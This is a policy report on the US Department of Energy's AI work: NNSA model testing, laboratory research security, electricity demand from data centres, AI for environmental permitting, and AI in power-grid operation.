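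### DOE's testing role since 2025

The agreement with Commerce cites Executive Order 14110 as background but takes its authority from older statutes, so it did not lapse when President Trump revoked the order. It runs until 2029, though either department can leave on 30 days' notice. In June 2025, Commerce turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and said CAISI would work with DOE and other agencies to evaluate models.

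NNSA's work with companies has also produced a safeguard. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier, developed with NNSA and DOE laboratories, that uses AI to separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about subjects such as nuclear power. Anthropic reported 96% accuracy in preliminary tests. This is the kind of result Fu had described to the House when she said that NNSA's analysis could inform measures to stop AI from helping "malevolent actors". It also shows a way around the secrecy problem, because NNSA can help a company recognise a worrying question without revealing the answer. But a preliminary test is weak evidence about everyday use. Nearly all real conversations about nuclear subjects are innocent, so even a low rate of false alarms could make the few worrying ones hard to find.

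DOE and NIST signed another memorandum in 2026. It is about using AI for research, whereas the 2024 agreement covered NNSA and its weapons experts. The new memorandum commits NIST and DOE's Office of Science to work together on the Genesis Mission in fields such as quantum science, biotechnology and materials, according to Bennet (2026), in *NIST, DOE Office of Science Sign MOU to Advance AI Efforts*. The agencies were still discussing what else to include.

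The government's newest testing scheme centres on cyberattacks. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order sets up a secret assessment of models' cyber abilities. Developers who take part give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before first releasing them to "trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

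The federation objects that nobody outside the NSA can catch its mistakes. It wants federally funded research centres to act as independent assessors. Its four examples include MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory but no DOE laboratories, although most of those have the same legal status. The objection also applies to NNSA, which designs its own nuclear-risk tests for AI models and judges the answers. Independent assessors would be harder to find for this work, because few people outside the weapons laboratories know enough to check it.

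It is hard to establish whether DOE has a part in the new scheme. The White House finalised the detailed framework on 3 August 2026 without disclosing the document or the measures it uses (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It was still unpublished in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The scheme focuses on hacking, so it has no obvious need for nuclear experts, but it could give NNSA earlier access to models if the agencies share them.

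The White House planned to exempt lower-cost open models from its AI vetting, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). NNSA has tested open models, and there is good reason to test them. A company can add a filter to a proprietary model or withdraw it, but it can't recall an open model that people have already downloaded. NNSA can test an open model after its release, but a bad result would then come too late to keep the model private.

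### Chinese researchers at the laboratories

The knowledge that lets NNSA test AI models also makes the laboratories a target for spies. At the September 2024 hearing, Senator John Barrasso, the committee's senior Republican, accused DOE of not taking the threat from China seriously. He cited a 2022 report in which the company Strider Technologies said that the Chinese Communist Party had targeted more than 160 Chinese nationals working at Los Alamos between 1987 and 2021. Barrasso said that researchers who returned to China had helped it develop military technology. He accepted that most of the Chinese nationals at the laboratories worked in good faith, but argued that the Chinese government could bribe them or threaten their families.

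He also accused the department of hiding evidence. In 2020, Congress required a study of counterintelligence at the laboratories, and DOE hired MITRE to carry it out. Barrasso said that MITRE delivered an unclassified report in April 2023 and that the Secretary of Energy then classified it. He said she also reassigned the head of DOE's intelligence office without explanation, and that the department refused his request to release the report. Barrasso did not ask Fu about any of this during his turn to question her, and she did not raise it.

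Barrasso asked her instead about the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of Chinese universities with close ties to the military. A 2020 Hoover Institution report had described them as a route by which American research reached China's armed forces. He asked why DOE "still collaborates with researchers" there. Fu replied that DOE, "as a government agency", had no "bilateral, ongoing cooperation" with these institutions. Her answer rules out an agreement between the department and one of the universities, but it doesn't rule out a laboratory scientist writing a paper with someone who works at one.

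Fu, who had worked on research security at the White House, described in more detail how the laboratories protect themselves. They screen foreign nationals before giving them access. Managers use a "risk matrix" covering different areas of sensitive technology to help decide who can work on which projects. DOE also bans participation in recruitment programmes sponsored by foreign governments. Classified work has much tighter restrictions. When Hoeven suggested that China could send people who would learn everything and then go home, Fu said that access was limited even inside the laboratories and that it was "not a free-for-all". But she admitted that DOE could not control where people went afterwards.

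Kaushik partly supported Fu, saying that DOE was "ahead of the curve" compared with other agencies and was already doing more than the government's research security guidance required. But he thought that publicly funded researchers should not work with anyone at the Seven Sons, which would close the gap her answer had left. He also warned that a risk matrix "cannot be a silver bullet" and said that officials first have to decide which research should be open at all. His example was hypersonics, the study of flight at more than five times the speed of sound, which the National Science Foundation had funded as basic research despite its military uses.

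He suggested that the laboratories physically separate open work from secure work, as an Air Force laboratory in Rome, New York, does by meeting university researchers in a building outside its gate. Many DOE laboratories already did something similar, he said, but it should be the norm. He also said the laboratories needed better rules for research with companies, because existing policies did not adequately protect commercially valuable results. That gap matters more as DOE relies on AI companies for models and computers.

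Kaushik did not want to shut Chinese researchers out. He cited a former counterintelligence chief's estimate that about one in a thousand of the 350,000 Chinese students who come to the United States each year, or about 350 people, acts in bad faith. If the country excluded everyone to stop them, it would lose a great deal of talent. Kaushik noted that 59% of top-tier AI researchers work in the United States, but only about 20% earned their first degree there.

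Kaushik also called for more openness about actual cases, saying that scientists want evidence but the government mostly gives them general warnings. He contrasted this with a case at the MD Anderson cancer centre, where officials published a letter describing an email that told someone to pass on privileged information. If Barrasso's account of the MITRE report is right, DOE did the opposite by classifying a study that might have shown its own scientists what the threat looked like.

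## Electricity for AI, and AI for the grid and permitting

AI models need a lot of electricity, and at the September 2024 hearing several senators doubted that the country would have enough in time. A company can build a data centre in a couple of years, but the power station and transmission line to serve it usually take longer. Divyansh Kaushik told the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources that, according to a Bloomberg article, a finished data centre in Virginia that needed 100 megawatts or more could wait about seven years for a grid connection.

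Joe Manchin, the chairman, foresaw "a real calamity". He cited figures from PJM, which operates the grid from New Jersey to Illinois, including his own state of West Virginia. PJM had found that 40 gigawatts of generation was at risk of retirement by 2030, and it expected only 30 gigawatts of equivalent new capacity. If all the plants at risk closed, the region would lose 10 gigawatts overall, even before new data centres added demand. Some may stay open, since owners can keep an old plant running if prices rise. Manchin also said that 2,600 gigawatts of proposed generation across the country was waiting an average of five years to connect to the grid.

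### What Fu said DOE could do

Fu told Senator Catherine Cortez Masto that data centres' electricity demand was doubling, but "from a very low base", and that the strain was local. She wanted DOE to bring utilities, data centre companies and officials together where demand was growing fastest. She also listed grants, loans, tax credits and technical assistance. The American Public Power Association reported that DOE had put its offers on a new website on 22 August.

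She had been more upbeat that July, when she called the growth in demand a "golden moment" for clean energy, according to Nextgov's *Energy looks to balance AI electricity demands and clean energy goals* (2024). Technology companies had promised to buy "clean firm power", low-carbon electricity that doesn't depend on the weather. The idea makes financial sense because nuclear and geothermal plants are expensive to build, and their developers need long-term customers such as data centres, which run day and night. But it does little about the timing. Fu admitted to the senators that companies wanted very large amounts of power very quickly, while DOE was looking at technologies "going out to 2030".

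DOE can lend money for a power station, but it doesn't decide which data centres a utility connects, and states approve most new transmission lines. That helps to explain why Fu emphasized bringing people together. Kaushik thought DOE's tools were "great" but wanted further action, including more efficient AI and faster grid connections. Manchin's own remedy, a bill to speed up permits for energy projects, never became law.

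The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts, gave DOE 16 recommendations on supplying data centres reliably and affordably. According to the American Public Power Association, its report covered how power use varies during AI training, how flexibly data centres and utilities could operate, and which generation and storage technologies looked promising. Flexibility could help soonest, since it needs no new power station. Utilities build the grid for a few hours of very high demand, so they could connect a data centre earlier if its owner agreed to pause training during those hours. Pausing training is easier than turning away users who are waiting for an answer, because a company can save a half-trained model and resume later.

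Cortez Masto reminded Fu that the federal government owns most of the land in Nevada. Fu replied that Savannah River National Laboratory had recently asked for information about putting data centres on federal land. The next administration took up the idea, and in July 2025 DOE chose four of its own sites for data centres and new power generation: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Developers who build at these sites don't have to find land, but they still need a power supply for the data centre.

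### How low the base was

When Fu testified, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory was still working on a study of data centres that she mentioned to Manchin. The study came out that December. The Department of Energy's *DOE Releases New Report Evaluating Increase in Electricity Demand from Data Centers* reports its findings that data centres used 58 terawatt-hours in 2014 and 176 in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity. Its projection for 2028 was between 325 and 580 terawatt-hours.

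The laboratory has since updated its estimates. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) puts data center use in 2024 at 192 terawatt-hours, or 4.7% of US electricity. Its central forecast for 2030 is 649 terawatt-hours, or 11.8%, within a range of 521 to 843 terawatt-hours.

Fu was right that the base was small, though 4.4% is higher than "very low" suggests. It also won't stay small for long, since growth from 192 to 649 terawatt-hours in six years means doubling about every three and a half years. But the update attributes only a third of the expected growth in US electricity use to data centres, which supports Fu's repeated point that new factories and the switch to electric vehicles and heating would need power too.

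The laboratory's forecast multiplies the number of servers that companies are likely to install by the electricity each one uses. This estimates demand and doesn't model a shortage of grid power, so actual use will be lower if utilities can't connect the data centres in time.

Other forecasters have kept revising their estimates. The research firm BloombergNEF expects US data centres to need 194 gigawatts by 2035, a fifth of the country's power, according to *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (James, 2026). Seven months earlier, BloombergNEF had forecast 106 gigawatts, already 36% more than its April 2025 forecast. Kaushik had warned the senators that nobody can add up the real demand, because companies keep their training plans secret and some requests for new data centres are speculative.

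National growth in electricity consumption has so far been modest. The US Energy Information Administration expects total consumption to rise by 2.2% in 2026, and by 3.7% in the commercial sector, which includes data centres, according to Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026).

The local figures are much higher, as Fu had suggested. In Oregon, data centres went from about 3% of electricity use to about 23% in a decade, and they account for 96% of the growth in power sales since 2020, according to Fortune's *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon’s electricity use* (2026). Aldern (2026), in *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring*, reports that the largest ("hyperscale") data centres take at least 10% of the electricity sold in four or more states. Fu's description of the problem has held up well, but the local effects aren't minor, because a state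 where a new industry takes nearly a quarter of the electricity has to find generation and transmission for it, however small the national percentage.

### Why efficiency may not reduce demand

Fu also argued that DOE knew how to make computers use less electricity. In her Senate testimony, Fu credited the Exascale Computing Project, which DOE ran with industry, with helping to deliver exascale computing on less than 20 megawatts. Experts had projected ten times as much when the project began. A megawatt is a million joules a second, so a machine that performs 10^18 operations a second on 20 megawatts uses

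(20 × 10^6) ÷ 10^18 = 2 × 10^−11 joules per operation.

The machine that the experts had projected would have used 2 × 10^−10.

Fu told the House in 2023 that the national laboratories had cut the energy needed for each operation 200-fold over two decades. *Accelerating AI Sustainability and Innovation at the Department of Energy* (Das, 2024) credits graphics processors, which brought a tenfold improvement in 2012 with Oak Ridge's Titan supercomputer and a 200-fold one by 2021. The Department of Energy's *What is Super Intelligence?* instead credits the Exascale Computing Project with a 200-fold improvement. That is hard to reconcile with Fu's Senate testimony that the exascale machines were a 400% improvement, or about fivefold, on the systems before them. Her claim of 200-fold over two decades is easier to believe, because it covers several generations of machines.

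Even a 200-fold improvement doesn't guarantee lower demand, because total energy is the energy per operation multiplied by the number of operations. Kaushik told the senators that the computation going into AI models had doubled every six months since 2010, which means it quadrupled every year. A 200-fold improvement over 20 years cuts the energy per operation by about 23% a year. If both rates held, the energy for training would grow each year by a factor of

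4 × 0.77 ≈ 3.1.

This is a rough illustration, because the efficiency figure describes DOE's supercomputers, and AI chips may have improved faster. But their energy use per operation would have to fall by three-quarters every year to keep total energy use constant.

Efficiency can also encourage people to use more computing. If a company halves the electricity needed to answer a question, and the lower price leads its customers to ask three times as many questions, its total electricity use rises by half.

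Efficiency gains kept data centres' electricity demand nearly flat from 2008 to 2014, according to slides from the Environmental Law Institute. Idle servers wasted less power, and companies moved work from small server rooms to large, efficient sites. Demand then roughly tripled by 2023. Berkeley Lab (2025) attributes much of the recent growth to AI servers. By April 2024, a DOE office was warning in slides by Kaarsberg (2024) that demand for microelectronics had begun to outpace efficiency gains. DOE had recruited 65 organisations to a pledge to improve chip efficiency over two decades.

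Energy per operation also leaves out the electricity servers use while idle. Smith and colleagues assume an idle AI server draws 20% of its maximum power. When they raise that to 30% for servers that answer users' requests, and assume those servers are also busier, their forecast for 2030 rises from 649 to 782 terawatt-hours. Data centre owners could therefore save a lot of electricity by managing their servers better, even without more efficient chips.

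### AI for environmental reviews

Fu thought AI was contributing to the shortage but could also help relieve it. Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), federal agencies have to study the environmental effects of a major project, such as a transmission line across federal land, before they approve it. In her House testimony, Fu said AI could potentially help shorten the planning and permitting of critical infrastructure "from years to weeks". In April 2024, DOE announced VoltAIc, an initiative to speed up permitting at the federal, state and local levels. It included PolicyAI, a testbed where researchers could develop language models for environmental reviews.

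The work starts with old reviews, which Fu said normally ended up in a huge binder on a shelf. Staff first turn these documents into machine-readable text. To make the text AI-ready, they then separate the chapters, tables and maps, and label each document with details such as the agency, project type and location. Fu told the senators that DOE had done this for "the entire corpus of NEPA documents", millions of pages, and had made them available to scientists and companies. Das, writing the same month, mentioned only "thousands" of documents, which sounds like far fewer than agencies have produced since NEPA took effect in 1970.

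Developers can then build tools on the collection. Someone reviewing a transmission line that crosses a river could search for earlier projects on the same river and see what biologists found there. The PolicyAI team was also studying how to sort public comments. A controversial project can attract thousands of letters, many of them copies of one template. A model could group the copies and sort the rest by subject, so that staff can focus on the substance. Agencies must respond to substantive comments, so if the model filed a farmer's detailed objection with the form letters, staff might miss it and an opponent could take the agency to court.

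Fu gave the Senate no figures for the time saved, and she said the team was still investigating most of PolicyAI's uses. A fair test would compare similar projects reviewed with and without the tools, and count errors and lawsuits as well as days. The most thorough reviews seem unlikely to finish in "weeks", because field biologists may need to wait for a breeding season and, when Fu testified, federal rules gave the public at least 45 days to comment on a draft.

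Faster reviews would also do little about the queue that worried Manchin. Grid operators such as PJM run that queue and study whether the wires can carry a new plant's output, an engineering question separate from the environmental review. VoltAIc could still help indirectly by getting new transmission lines approved sooner.

### AI in grid operation

Executive Order 14110 gave DOE 180 days to report on AI and the grid, according to the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's *Recommendations on Artificial Intelligence for the U.S. Department of Energy* (2024). The risks of using AI on the grid vary widely across its possible uses, from planning to operation. Former deputy secretary David Turk told Congress that AI already recommends the best size and location for wind and solar projects (Turk, 2025). Engineers have months to check such a recommendation, but a control-room operator may have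 minutes, and some protective equipment has to act in a fraction of a second.

Fu's phrase "lights on or lights off" applies most directly to the control room. Das lists four dangers that DOE's cybersecurity office identified, and the trustworthy training data Fu called for helps with only some of them. One danger is that an attacker manipulates a model into giving wrong results. For example, a hacker could alter live sensor readings to make a healthy power line look overloaded, and even a well-trained model might then recommend switching it off.

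In her House testimony, Fu said the laboratories were working with industry and universities on AI tools that detect and limit cyberattacks on local power networks. They planned to test the tools on real hardware connected to a simulated grid, and to build software in which a red team could attack the tools. The sensors that give attackers more targets also provide more data for the tools to learn from.

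She also described a less risky use. When one power line fails, its electricity shifts to neighbouring lines, which may overload and fail in turn. Grid operators prepare automatic responses to stop such a cascade, for instance by disconnecting a power station or some customers. DOE was looking at how analysis of past cascades could help judge whether those responses work and which equipment to restore first after a blackout. Engineers can do this long before a storm and discard a bad suggestion without anyone losing power. For AI in critical settings such as the control room, Fu wanted "appropriate human oversight", which is hard to provide when decisions must be made faster than a person can read them.
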